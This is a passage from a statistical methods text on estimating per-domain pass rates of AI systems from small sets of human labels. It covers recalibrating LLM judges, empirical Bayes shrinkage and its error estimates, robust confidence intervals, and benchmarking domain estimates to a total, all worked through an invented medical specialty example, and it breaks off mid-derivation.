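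Shrinking toward the raw judge wastes information when the judge is consistently too lenient. In the medical example, the line predicts 0.74 where the judge's average is 0.85. If the judge were about 11 points too lenient in every specialty, with the same spread of 0.06, the best $\omega$ for shrinking toward the raw judge would be about 0.016. The rheumatology estimate would be 0.72, almost the same as with the line, but the typical error over all specialties would be 0.080 instead of 0.052. Li and Ignatiadis's comparisons don't include such a regression line. It seems worth fitting one with 40 domains, though the raw judge may be a safer target when there are very few.

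### Recalibrating the judge on other tasks

Both forms of shrinkage pull a domain's estimate toward a number that may be wrong for that domain. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) avoid this bias by using the other tasks only to improve the judge.

To estimate the mean for one task, they collect the labelled outputs of all the other tasks and fit a curve $s$ that converts a judge's score into the label to expect. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. They then apply the curve to the target task and correct the result with that task's own labels:

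$$\hat\theta_i=\frac1{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}s(f_{ij})+\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j\in S_i}\big(y_{ij}-s(f_{ij})\big).$$

This is the difference estimator with $s(f_{ij})$ as the judge's score. It remains unbiased even if the curve fits badly, because the curve doesn't depend on the target task's labels.

The gain has a limit, which Emmenegger and colleagues prove. Suppose the curve is a straight line, $s(f)=af+b$. The constant $b$ cancels in the correction. PPI++ multiplies the judge's scores by the best $\lambda$ anyway, so it compensates exactly for any nonzero $a$. Linear recalibration therefore gains nothing over PPI++. A curve can reduce the variance by at most

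$$\frac1n\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)S_Y^2\,(R^2-\rho^2),$$

where $S_Y^2$ is the variance of the labels, $\rho^2$ is the share of it that a straight line in the judge's score explains, and $R^2$ is the share that the best curve explains.

Suppose a judge gave scores from 0 to 100, and a line explained 13% of the variance in the physicians' labels while a curve explained 25%. Then 20 labels would be worth about 27 with the curve, compared with 23 with the line. But the judge in the medical example only passes or fails answers. With two possible scores, a straight line can match any curve, so recalibration could not improve on the best PPI++ estimate. An evaluator who wants to use the method should ask the judge for graded scores.

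The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the best $\lambda$. With 20 labels, even a straight line learned from other tasks can help, because the evaluator doesn't have to fit a slope to so few points. A pooled slope helped GREG for the same reason.

Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to an audit of election information. Other researchers had asked language models questions about the 2024 US presidential election, sometimes adding a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Black". The audit tests whether such a statement changes the substance of the answer. Each of its 72 tasks compares two versions of the prompt on one of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.0 Pro, over 186 questions. For 40 pairs of answers per task, people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The target of five ratings per pair required 14,400 ratings from 5,760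 participants. GPT-5 mini, the judge, scored every pair.

They first tested the methods with GPT-5 mini's scores in place of the human ratings and the older GPT-4o mini as the judge, so that they knew the true averages. Recalibration on other tasks gave the lowest errors and the narrowest intervals, even compared with PPI++. The relationship between the two models' scores was visibly curved, as the theorem requires. But with few labels, every method's intervals contained the true average too rarely when $\lambda$ came from those same labels. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 improved coverage and hardly changed the error of the recalibrated estimates.

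For the human ratings they therefore fixed $\lambda$ at 1, and recalibration again narrowed the intervals. This is weaker evidence than the rehearsal. People rated only 40 of the 186 pairs in each task, so nobody knows the true averages or whether the intervals contained them. The theorem also doesn't apply when $\lambda$ is fixed at 1. If the judge's scores are too spread out, a linear rescaling would narrow the intervals as well, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the curve.

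Recalibration works best when the judge makes similar mistakes on every task. In simulations, Emmenegger and colleagues varied how much the relationship between score and label differed from task to task. When it differed widely, the pooled curve fitted no task well, and blending that curve with one fitted to the target task's own labels worked better. Blending needs more labels from the target task, because it learns part of the curve from them.

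An evaluator can combine the approaches by recalibrating the judge first and then shrinking the resulting estimates. The choice of approach depends partly on how people will use the results. For an overview of 40 specialties, shrinkage with a good predictor should give the smallest average error. If a hospital is deciding about rheumatology alone, a recalibrated estimate based on rheumatology's own labels is easier to defend, though with 20 labels its interval will still be wide.

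## Estimating the error of each domain estimate

Shrinkage gave an estimate of 0.71 for the invented rheumatology data, with a typical error of 0.052, the square root of $\gamma d$. That figure for the error is too low because it leaves out the uncertainty in the regression line and the between-specialty variance $\sigma^2$, which are both estimated from the same 40 noisy results.

### Three sources of error

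N. G. N. Prasad and J. N. K. Rao published the standard approximation in 1990. Steorts and Ghosh (2013), in *On Estimation of Mean Squared Errors of Benchmarked Empirical Bayes Estimators*, write it out for the Fay–Herriot model. The mean squared error of a shrunken estimate is roughly $g_1+g_2+g_3$, where

$$g_1=\gamma_id_i,\qquad g_2=(1-\gamma_i)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat m_i),\qquad g_3=\frac{(1-\gamma_i)^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}\,\text{Var}(\hat\sigma^2).$$

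The term $g_1$ is the error that would remain if the line and $\sigma^2$ were known. The line's prediction $\hat m_i$ has sampling error, and $g_2$ is the part of it that enters the estimate. A wrong value of $\sigma^2$ also makes the weight $\gamma_i$ wrong, and $g_3$ measures the resulting error.

The line has two coefficients and is fitted to 40 specialties, so its prediction for a typical specialty has a variance of about 2/40 of 0.0146, or 0.0007. The estimate of $\sigma^2$ has a standard error of about 0.0033. For rheumatology, $g_1$ is 0.0027, and $g_2$ and $g_3$ are each about 0.0004. Including $g_2$ and $g_3$ raises the typical error from 0.052 to 0.060.

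To use the approximation, the evaluator has to substitute the estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ for the unknown $\sigma^2$, which makes $g_1$ too small on average. As $\sigma^2$ grows, $g_1 = \gamma d$ rises steeply at first and then levels off, so an overestimate of $\sigma^2$ raises $g_1$ by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0036. An estimate one standard error too high (0.0069) would give a $g_1$ of 0.0042, and an estimate one standard error too low (0.0003) would give 0.0003. These average 0.0023, about 0.0004 below the correct value.

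That shortfall is the same size as $g_3$, and this is true in general, apart from terms that become negligible with many domains. The Prasad–Rao estimator therefore counts $g_3$ twice, once for the error from the wrong weight and once to make up for the shortfall in $g_1$:

$$\widehat{\text{MSE}}_i=g_1(\hat\sigma^2)+g_2(\hat\sigma^2)+2g_3(\hat\sigma^2).$$

If $\hat\sigma^2$ is exactly right, the evaluator reports a typical error of 0.063 for rheumatology. This is a fifth more than 0.052, but well below the 0.105 of the unshrunken GREG estimate.

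The approximation assumes normal errors and many domains, and it works badly when $\hat\sigma^2$ is close to zero. As the previous section showed, $\hat\sigma^2$ would be exactly zero in about one draw out of seven. In those draws, the simple formula $\gamma d$ would give an error of zero for every specialty. The Prasad–Rao formula would give about 0.041, which is closer to the actual typical error of about 0.06 but still too low.

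### Recomputing instead of deriving

For models without such a formula, including those that predict the log-odds of a pass, the evaluator can estimate the error by repeating the analysis many times. Pfeffermann's review, *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013), describes two ways to do this.

The *jackknife* leaves out one specialty at a time and refits the model to the other 39. If rheumatology's estimate changes a lot across refits, the fitted line and variance are adding a lot of error. The sum of the squared changes, multiplied by 39/40, estimates this added error. The evaluator can also use the refits to estimate the simple formula's bias and correct it.

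The *parametric bootstrap* simulates evaluations from the fitted model. Each simulation draws 40 true pass rates and a set of labels, runs the full analysis on the labels, and compares the resulting estimates with the drawn pass rates. The average squared difference over many simulations estimates the mean squared error. This estimate is biased because the simulations use $\hat\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$. A double bootstrap runs further simulations inside each simulation to estimate that bias and remove most of it.

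These corrections can produce negative estimates of mean squared error. This happened for many states when Steorts and Ghosh applied a bias-corrected bootstrap to the US Census Bureau's 1997 state child poverty model, for which $\hat\sigma^2$ was zero. They advise against the bootstrap when $\hat\sigma^2$ is too close to zero, which could easily happen with 40 specialties and 20 labels each.

A Bayesian version of the model, like the one Kawano and colleagues fitted, needs no separate correction because its reported uncertainty already includes the errors in the line and in $\sigma^2$. The result does depend on the prior chosen for $\sigma^2$. For unit-level models, *Small Area Estimation using EBLUPs under the Nested Error Regression Model* (Lyu, 2022) proposed a formula that is simpler than Prasad and Rao's and did as well or better in simulations with small samples.

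### The error for rheumatology itself

All these methods estimate the error averaged over the true pass rates that the model allows, some close to the line and a few far from it. But a hospital that wants to use the system in rheumatology needs to know how large the error is for rheumatology, whose true pass rate is a fixed number. Dong and Li call the average over possible true values the unconditional MSE, and the error for one fixed true value the conditional MSE. They note that most theory concerns the unconditional MSE.

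If we treat the line and the weight as known, the conditional MSE is

$$\gamma_i^2d_i+(1-\gamma_i)^2(\theta_i-m_i)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the shrunken estimate and the second is its squared bias. Suppose rheumatology's true pass rate is 0.60, 14 points below the line's prediction of 0.74. The estimate will then be about 10.5 points too high on average, and its root mean squared error will be 0.109. This is about twice the reported 0.052 and slightly larger than the GREG estimate's 0.105. The Prasad–Rao correction hardly helps, because it accounts for errors in fitting the line and not for rheumatology's distance from it.

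The table shows how the error depends on that distance. The last column gives the share of samples in which the usual 95% interval (the estimate ± 1.96 × 0.052) would contain the true pass rate.

| Distance of the true pass rate from the line | Root mean squared error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.026 | over 99% |
| 6 points | 0.052 | 99% |
| 10 points | 0.080 | 85% |
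| 14 points | 0.109 | 45% |
| 20 points | 0.153 | 3% |

Shrinkage is more accurate than GREG when the squared distance is below $d+2\sigma^2$, which here means a distance under 13.5 points. If the model is right, about 39 of the 40 specialties meet that condition. The exception is likely to be a specialty where the system does much worse or much better than the judge's grades suggest, and evaluators often break results down by domain to find such cases. When the system does worse than predicted, shrinkage also makes it look better than it is.

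The labels would probably not reveal the problem. The GREG estimate for rheumatology is 0.12 below the line, which is the typical gap produced by label noise and real differences together. Even if the true pass rate were 0.60, the gap would exceed twice its typical size in fewer than one in five samples.

### An unbiased estimate that is too noisy to use

It is possible to estimate the conditional error without assuming anything about how specialties scatter around the line. Rivest and Belmonte studied such estimators in 2000. For a fixed line and weight, the unbiased estimate is the expression that Li and Ignatiadis average over domains to choose their weights:

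$$(2\gamma_i-1)d_i+(1-\gamma_i)^2(z_i-m_i)^2.$$

For rheumatology this estimate is 0.0023, which implies a typical error of 0.048. But if the true pass rate were 0.60, the correct value would be 0.0118, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.019 and be negative in about a third of samples. If the model were right, more than half of the 40 specialties would get a negative estimate.

The formula estimates the specialty's true distance from the line using a single noisy gap, and squaring the gap magnifies the noise. More labels in rheumatology would help, but with enough of them the evaluator wouldn't need shrinkage. In 2019, Pfeffermann and Ben-Hur were still looking for a better way to estimate the design-based error.

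One compromise is to average the unbiased estimates over many domains. Over all 40 specialties, the standard error of the average would be about 0.002, compared with a true average of 0.0027. The average is a useful check on the model as a whole, but it can't identify the specialty with the large error. An evaluator could instead average within groups, such as the specialties where the judge is most generous, though smaller groups give noisier averages.

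Another compromise is a weighted average of the unbiased estimate and the model's estimate for the same domain. If the unbiased estimate got a quarter of the weight and the true pass rate were 0.60, the combined estimate of the mean squared error would average 0.0050, which implies a typical error of about 0.070. This still understates the error, but by less than the model's 0.052 does, and its standard error is about 0.005, compared with 0.019 for the unbiased estimate.

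*New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* describes a compromise that Lohr and Rao proposed in 2009, a version of the jackknife that estimates a domain's error given the labels observed in that domain. For pass/fail models, this makes the reported error depend on the domain's own results. The method still averages over the true pass rates that are plausible under the model given those labels, so a misleading model can still make the error look too small.

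### Coverage on average and in each domain

Confidence intervals have the same ambiguity. A 95% interval is normally meant to contain the true value of one particular quantity in 95% of repeated samples. Intervals for shrunken estimates are usually meant to contain the true values 95% of the time on average over all the domains. In the table above, intervals for specialties on the line almost always contain the true value and intervals for those far from it rarely do, but average coverage is 95% if the distances from the line follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points.

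If the specialties' distances from the line don't follow a normal distribution, even the average coverage can be too low. Suppose 34 of the 40 specialties were exactly on the line and the other six were 15.5 points away from it. The standard deviation would still be about 6 points, so the evaluator would compute the same intervals. Those intervals would almost always contain the true pass rate for the 34 specialties, but only 29% of the time for the other six. Average coverage would be 89%. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) proves that average coverage can fall as low as 74%, and that the risk grows with shrinkage.

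They also constructed wider intervals that guarantee average coverage whatever the distribution of the distances. Their method finds the distribution with the estimated variance that gives the lowest average coverage, then widens the intervals until average coverage under that distribution reaches 95%. For rheumatology, the interval would widen from ±0.10 to about ±0.16, still narrower than GREG's ±0.21. The method can also use the fourth moment of the distances, which reflects how common extreme values are, so that the interval stays close to the ordinary one when the distances look normal.

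The robust interval still doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for an individual specialty. If rheumatology's true pass rate were 20 points from the line, an interval of ±0.16 would contain it in only about 63% of samples. Armstrong and colleagues accept this because anyone who shrinks estimates has already chosen good results for the group over protection for each member. They also point to a classical result, which implies that intervals with 95% coverage for every domain can't be more than 15% shorter on average than the ordinary unshrunken ones. For rheumatology, that would mean about ±0.17 at best.

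Fogliato and colleagues applied these robust intervals to language models, and average coverage was above 90% in most of their tests. They warn that readers who misunderstand the guarantee may draw unsupported conclusions when testing hypotheses about particular topics. If a hospital asks whether the system passes at least 70% of the time in rheumatology, the evaluator should therefore use the GREG interval or collect more labels.

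### Twenty passes out of twenty

As the previous section showed, the model doesn't shrink a 100% pass rate, because the estimated sampling variance is zero. The estimated error of that pass rate is also zero.

Perfect scores are common where a system does well. With a true pass rate of 95%, about 36% of samples of 20 would contain no failures. Even when a sample contains a few failures, the estimated variance is unreliable if the pass rate is high. It typically varies by about 90% from sample to sample at a true pass rate of 95%, compared with about 12% at 60%.

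The simplest remedy is the smoothing already mentioned, and the evaluator can use the pass rate predicted by the line to compute the variance. Suppose the line predicts 0.90 in another specialty and all 20 answers pass. The variance would be 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045, the weight $\gamma$ would be 0.44, and the estimate would be 0.94 instead of 1.00. The evaluator could also add two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures before computing the variance, a correction that Agresti and Coull proposed for proportions. With 22 passes out of 24, the standard error is about 0.056.

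A more thorough remedy is to drop the normal approximation and model the labels as passes and failures. In the *logistic mixed model*,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1f_{ij}+v_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that answer $j$ passes. Twenty passes then count as evidence for a high pass rate but not as proof of a perfect one, and no separate variance estimate is needed. Dong and Li use a related model, the beta-binomial, which also allows for units sampled together being alike. It is not enough to convert the direct estimate to log-odds and use an ordinary Fay–Herriot model, because the log-odds of a 100% pass rate are infinite.

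A judge that agrees with the physicians on all 20 answers causes the same problem. All 20 observed errors would be zero, so the difference estimator's standard error would also be zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests adding two imaginary labelled answers, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the standard error rises to about 0.066. Arawjo recommends disclosing the imaginary answers.

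### Intervals that hold up below 100 labels

Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. To choose its default methods, he simulated small evaluations with known true scores and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. For pass/fail results, he used 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated samples for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The table gives the average coverage of the 95% intervals.

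| Interval | 15 labels | 30 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |

The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The bootstrap interval comes from resampling the observed labels. Both shrink to a single point when every label is the same, which explains most of their poor results. A system with a 98% pass rate would pass all 20 sampled answers about two thirds of the time. The Wilson interval doesn't shrink to a point, and for 20 passes out of 20 it runs from 0.84 to 1.

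Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, so the Wald interval looks worse in the table than it would in many evaluations. On samples from real test results, the Wald interval's coverage was 85% with 15 labels and 95% with 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 96% throughout, so there is little reason to use the Wald interval for a plain pass rate.

For graded scores, Arawjo recommends computing an ordinary t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, so the interval stays within the range of possible scores. Its average coverage was at least 95% at every sample size he tested. When two systems answer the same questions, he recommends the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between their pass rates. Its coverage never fell below 90%, whereas the bootstrap's averaged 63% with 15 questions.

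Each of these intervals is for a single average or difference. With 40 independent 95% intervals, there is an 87% chance that at least one misses the true value, which matters when someone scans all 40 specialties for the worst. The Šidák correction, which evalstats applies to multiple comparisons, gives 95% confidence in all 40 intervals at once by making each about 1.6 times as wide.

Evalstats also corrects an AI judge's scores with a version of PPI++. It gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 for each system or condition. He considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the labels is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. In rheumatology the squared correlation is 0.13, so by this rule the physicians should use only their own labels for a direct estimate. The rule doesn't cover shrinkage,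 where the judge can still help predict which specialties are hard.

The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement rate is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems with no true difference, scored by a biased judge. For scores on a five-point scale, uncorrected tests found false differences most often when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so even a small bias toward one system looks statistically significant.

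### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to ask for this kind of information. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and notes that it includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to give confidence intervals and reduce the effect of judges' errors, but he objects that such guidelines often don't specify which methods to use, particularly for small samples.

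The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Best Practice* (2026), it asks evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample and to check the automated judge for bias and calibration. The document does not cover how to interpret the results.

A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends mixed models, the family that includes the logistic model above. NIST reports that in a trial on 22 language models and three test sets, mixed models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression.

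An evaluator who meets a general request for confidence intervals can still mislead readers about a shrunken estimate, because the interval looks the same whether its coverage holds for each domain or only on average. It would be clearer to state which kind of coverage the interval has and report the unshrunken estimate alongside. For rheumatology, the unshrunken GREG estimate is 0.62, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.83. The shrunken estimate is 0.71, with a robust interval from about 0.55 to 0.87 that has 95% coverage only on average over the 40 specialties.

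## Making domain estimates agree with a reliable total

In the invented medical data, the 40 shrunken estimates average 0.76, but the overall pass rate from the 800 labels is 0.73 (standard error about 0.016). The specialties are all the same size, so a reader who averages the published estimates will get an overall rate 3 points above the published one and may wonder which to believe.

Survey statisticians would *benchmark* the estimates, adjusting them to match the more reliable total. *Benchmarking Priors* (Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to economic time series, where monthly inventory figures had to match yearly totals.

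Statistical agencies often require this agreement. The US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates program (SAIPE) produces child poverty figures that officials use to allocate federal money. *Two-stage Benchmarking as Applied to Small Area Estimation* (Ghosh and Steorts, 2013) describes how the Bureau adjusts its state estimates to match the national figure, then its county estimates to match the adjusted state ones. In *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, Datta and Ghosh (2012) note that agreement may be politically necessary to convince legislators that small area estimates are useful. They also give a statistical reason: survey designers plan for accuracy in the total, whereas the model behind the small area estimates often gets no real check.

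### Why shrunken estimates don't add up

Shrinkage moves each direct estimate $z_i$ a fraction $1-\gamma_i$ of the way toward the line's prediction $m_i$. Let $\tilde\theta_i$ be the result and $w_i$ the specialty's share of all answers, here 1/40. Then

$$\sum_i w_iz_i-\sum_i w_i\tilde\theta_i=\sum_i w_i(1-\gamma_i)(z_i-m_i).$$

The gap is therefore a weighted average of the specialties' distances from the line, with more weight on the specialties that shrink more. If the line has an intercept, fitting it makes a different weighted average of these distances zero, in which specialty $i$ has weight $1/(\sigma^2+d_i)$. If all specialties also have the same size and sampling variance, the two sets of weights are proportional and the gap is zero.

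The physicians labelled 20 answers in each of 40 equally large specialties, so a gap of 3 points needs some other explanation. Starting from GREG estimates instead of raw pass rates would typically shift the average by only about half a point. A more likely cause is that the evaluator estimated each specialty's variance from its own 20 labels. Suppose the line has to make the same prediction for two specialties, one with 12 passes and one with 18. Their estimated variances are 0.0120 and 0.0045, so the fit gives the better result more weight and predicts 0.80 for both, although the two pass rates average 0.75. The weaker result also shrinks more toward that prediction, so the final estimates are 0.75 and 0.84, which again average 0.80. Using one smoothed variance for all specialties would prevent this gap.

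A gap is usually harder to avoid in surveys with unequal samples. *Direct-Assisted Bayesian Unit-level Modeling for Small Area Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence* (McGovern, Wilson and Wakefield, 2024) estimated newborn mortality in Zambia's 115 districts from an average of 115 births and 2.8 deaths per district. Its standard model shrank the district estimates to between 22 and 26 deaths per 1,000 births. Allowing each province its own level widened the range to between 18 and 33, but in some provinces the combined district estimates still differed substantially from the direct provincial estimate.

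### Spreading the correction

The simplest remedy is to multiply every estimate by the same ratio, 0.73/0.76, which lowers rheumatology from 0.711 to 0.683. Subtracting 0.03 from every estimate instead gives nearly the same result for rheumatology, 0.681. Both methods leave the ranking of the specialties unchanged.

The choice of method matters more for specialties with high pass rates. The ratio method lowers a pass rate of 0.95 to 0.91, but applying it to failure rates, which multiplies them by 0.27/0.24, gives the same specialty a pass rate of 0.94. The data give no reason to prefer either version. Both simple methods can also produce impossible values. If the estimates were too low instead of too high, multiplying by 0.76/0.73 would raise a pass rate of 0.97 to 1.01.

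Wang, Fuller and Qu in 2008, and then Datta, Ghosh and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Benchmarking with Applications to Small Area Estimation*, derived a more general adjustment. It changes the estimates as little as possible while making them match the total $t$. The evaluator chooses a positive number $\phi_i$ for each domain to say how costly it is to move that estimate, then minimises

$$\sum_i\phi_i(\delta_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\delta_i=t,$$

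where $\delta_i$ is the adjusted estimate. Adding the constraint with a multiplier $2\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\phi_i(\delta_i-\tilde\theta_i)=\lambda w_i$, so each estimate moves by $\lambda w_i/\phi_i$. These moves have to close the gap $G=t-\sum_k w_k\tilde\theta_k$, which determines $\lambda$:

$$\delta_i=\tilde\theta_i+\frac{w_i/\phi_i}{\sum_k w_k^2/\phi_k}\,G.$$

*Smoothing, Clustering, and Benchmarking for Small Area Estimation* (Steorts, 2018) describes this geometrically as a projection. Among all sets of estimates that satisfy the constraint, the formula gives the set closest to the original one. The simple methods are special cases of this projection.

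| Choice of $\phi_i$ | Correction to domain $i$ |
|---|---|
| $w_i$ | The same for every domain (subtraction) |
| $w_i/\tilde\theta_i$ | Proportional to the estimate (ratio) |
| $1/\text{MSE}_i$ | Proportional to the domain's size times its mean squared error |

The last choice is usually the most sensible, because it makes the largest changes where the estimates are least certain. Suppose the physicians had labelled 200 rheumatology answers instead of 20. The rheumatology estimate would have a mean squared error of about 0.0008, compared with 0.0027 for the other specialties. It would then move down by about 1 point, and the others by slightly more than 3.

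The ratio method does not account for such differences, and *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* points out that it can therefore destroy design consistency. If physicians graded all 2,000 rheumatology answers, they would know the rheumatology pass rate exactly, yet the ratio method would still lower it by 4%. With $\phi_i=1/\text{MSE}_i$, the correction would be zero.

Sugasawa, Kobayashi and Kawakubo (2024), in *Bayesian Benchmarking Small Area Estimation via Entropic Tilting*, derive nearly the same rule without requiring the evaluator to choose weights. They take the model's distribution of plausible values for all domains and find the closest distribution whose average matches the total. In the Fay–Herriot model, this shifts each domain's estimate roughly in proportion to the domain's size times the estimate's remaining variance.

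None of these adjustments restores the spread that shrinkage removes. In the medical example, true pass rates typically lie 6 points from the line, but the shrunken estimates lie only about 3 points from it. Datta and colleagues therefore also proposed stretching the estimates away from their average until their spread matches a target. This shows more realistically how much specialties differ, but increases the average error for individual specialties.

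### Building the total into the model

An evaluator can also build the model so that its estimates agree with the total without a later adjustment. Wang, Fuller and Qu did this by adding one predictor to the regression, $w_id_i$, the domain's share multiplied by its sampling variance. Least squares fits the line so that the weighted residuals, multiplied by any predictor, sum to zero. For this predictor, that sum is the gap between the combined domain estimates and the total, so the gap is zero. The weighted unit-level estimator of You and Rao also needs no separate adjustment.

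The *benchmarking priors* of Bhowmick and colleagues go further by allowing only sets of true values that satisfy the constraint exactly. A Bayesian Fay–Herriot model normally lets each domain's true value vary independently around the line. With 40 equally large specialties, the benchmarking prior shifts the line until its predictions average 0.73 and gives the deviations from the line a correlation of −1/39, so if one specialty is better than predicted, the others must on average be slightly worse. Every set of pass rates drawn from the fitted model then matches the total, and the intervals also account for the constraint.

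They tested this in 500 simulated surveys, using the exact true total as the constraint. The table gives mean squared errors for 40 areas.

| Method | Correct model | Three predictors missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 15.90 | 16.14 |
| Fay–Herriot model | 7.60 | 8.88 |
| Weighted adjustment afterwards | 7.25 | 8.34 |
| Benchmarking prior | 7.47 | 7.23 |

The weighted adjustment did slightly better than the prior when the model was correct. The prior reduced the Fay–Herriot model's error by 19% when predictors were missing. But the missing predictors raised the true values by about 6 units on average, and the fitted model apparently had no intercept to absorb this. Much of its error was therefore probably shared by all areas, and a total can correct shared error. An evaluator with 800 labels also doesn't have an exact total.

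When a total is uncertain, it makes more sense to require approximate agreement. Okonek and Wakefield (2022), in *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking*, do this by filtering. They draw a set of domain values from an ordinary fitted model, compute its weighted average $a$, and keep the set with probability

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-t)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the total. Sets that nearly match the total usually survive, and sets far from it rarely do. Suppose a separate panel of physicians had graded 800 other answers and obtained the 0.73. The model's own average would be about as uncertain as theirs, so this method would close about half of the gap. The specialties would average about 0.745, and rheumatology's estimate would be about 0.695. All the surviving values would also lie between 0 and 1, provided the model itself respects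 those limits.

Models that work with log-odds should be benchmarked on the pass rates themselves, because an average of log-odds doesn't generally convert back to the average pass rate. Two specialties with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.70, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.75. Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data*, extend the benchmarking prior to such models by imposing the constraint on the original scale. They developed the method for poverty counts, which SAIPE models as logarithms, but it also covers proportions.

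### What the adjustment costs

If the model is correct and the total comes from the same data, benchmarking can only make the estimates less accurate on average. Steorts and Ghosh calculated the loss for subtraction in the Fay–Herriot model. It adds a fourth term, $g_4$, to the three in the error formula of the previous section:

$$g_4=\sum_i w_i^2(1-\gamma_i)^2(\sigma^2+d_i)-c,$$

where $c$ accounts for fitting the line to the same data. The term is the same for every domain and equals the expected squared gap. It shrinks in proportion to one over the number of domains, as long as a few large domains don't dominate the total.

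For the 40 specialties, the first part of $g_4$ is about 0.0002, so benchmarking would raise the typical error from 0.060 to 0.062 at most. With ten specialties, the added squared error could be four times as large. Steorts and Ghosh found that benchmarking the estimates from SAIPE's 1997 state model added 0.025 squared percentage points to mean squared errors of about 0.9 to 5.9.

Adjusting the domain estimates to match a reliable total slightly reduces accuracy if the model is right, but may improve it by much more if the model is wrong in the same direction in every domain.

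### Correcting the gap or questioning the model

A gap of 3 points is nearly two standard errors of the overall pass rate. If the true rate were 0.76, a random sample of 800 would miss it by at least that much about 6% of the time. That isn't a good reason by itself to adjust the estimates, because the calculation treats 0.76 as fixed. The shrunken estimates come from the same 800 labels, so a sample that happens to contain too many bad answers lowers both them and the total.

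It is better to compare the gap with the square root of $g_4$, which is the typical gap that a correct model would produce. In the 1997 SAIPE data, this was 0.16 percentage points and the actual gap was 0.17, so the gap was not a concern. For the medical data, the typical gap is at most about 1.4 points, or 1.5 allowing for the GREG starting estimates, and a line fitted to the same labels should make it much smaller. The actual gap is at least twice as large, so the evaluator should treat it as a sign that something is wrong. Okonek and Wakefield also warn that a large discrepancy may mean the model doesn't suit the data.

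The evaluator should therefore look for the cause before adjusting the estimates. Refitting the model with smoothed variances would show whether the unequal variances caused the gap. The gap could also come from a programming error, such as leaving out the sampling weights or averaging the specialties with the wrong sizes. If a gap of that size remains, the regression may need another predictor.

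Benchmarking can hide such problems because the adjusted estimates always match the total. In the 1999 SAIPE data, the ordinary model's state estimates combined to a child poverty rate of 14.76%, compared with 15.9% in the national survey. Bhowmick and colleagues used their prior to make the estimates match the survey, which raised the estimates for the poorest states most. This may have improved the estimates, but a gap of more than a percentage point could equally come from a fault in the model that varies from state to state.

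### Using the same labels twice

Survey statisticians distinguish *external* benchmarking, where the total comes from another source, from *internal* benchmarking, where the total and the domain estimates come from the same data. *Benchmarking Priors* concerns the external kind, and even its correct model gained accuracy because the true total was new information. The physicians' total would be internal, so it adds no evidence about the answers beyond the 40 specialties' labels.

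Methods for external totals give misleading intervals when used with an internal total. The filtering method, for example, would treat the 0.73 as independent of the specialty estimates. Its standard error for the overall pass rate would be about 0.011 instead of 0.016, a precision that would require about 1,600 labels. Okonek and Wakefield restrict their method to external totals for this reason.

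McGovern and colleagues designed their Zambian models for internal totals. They split the probability of the observed deaths into two parts, one for the number of deaths in a province and one for how those deaths divide among the sampled clusters. They then modified the model to include the direct provincial estimates and to account for the fact that these come from the same survey. One version must match these estimates exactly, and the other allows for their uncertainty. For the medical example, subtraction with the Steorts–Ghosh error formula is simpler, because the formula assumes an internal total.

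### What a matching total proves

Benchmarking forces the estimates to match the total, so the match is not evidence of their quality. A match before any adjustment is only weak evidence, because an evaluator could assign the overall pass rate of 0.73 to all 40 specialties and match the total without learning anything about any specialty.

To see which errors a total can correct, let $e_i$ be the error of specialty $i$'s estimate, $\bar e$ the average of these errors and $s$ the error of the total itself. Subtraction changes each error to $e_i-\bar e+s$, so the average squared error becomes

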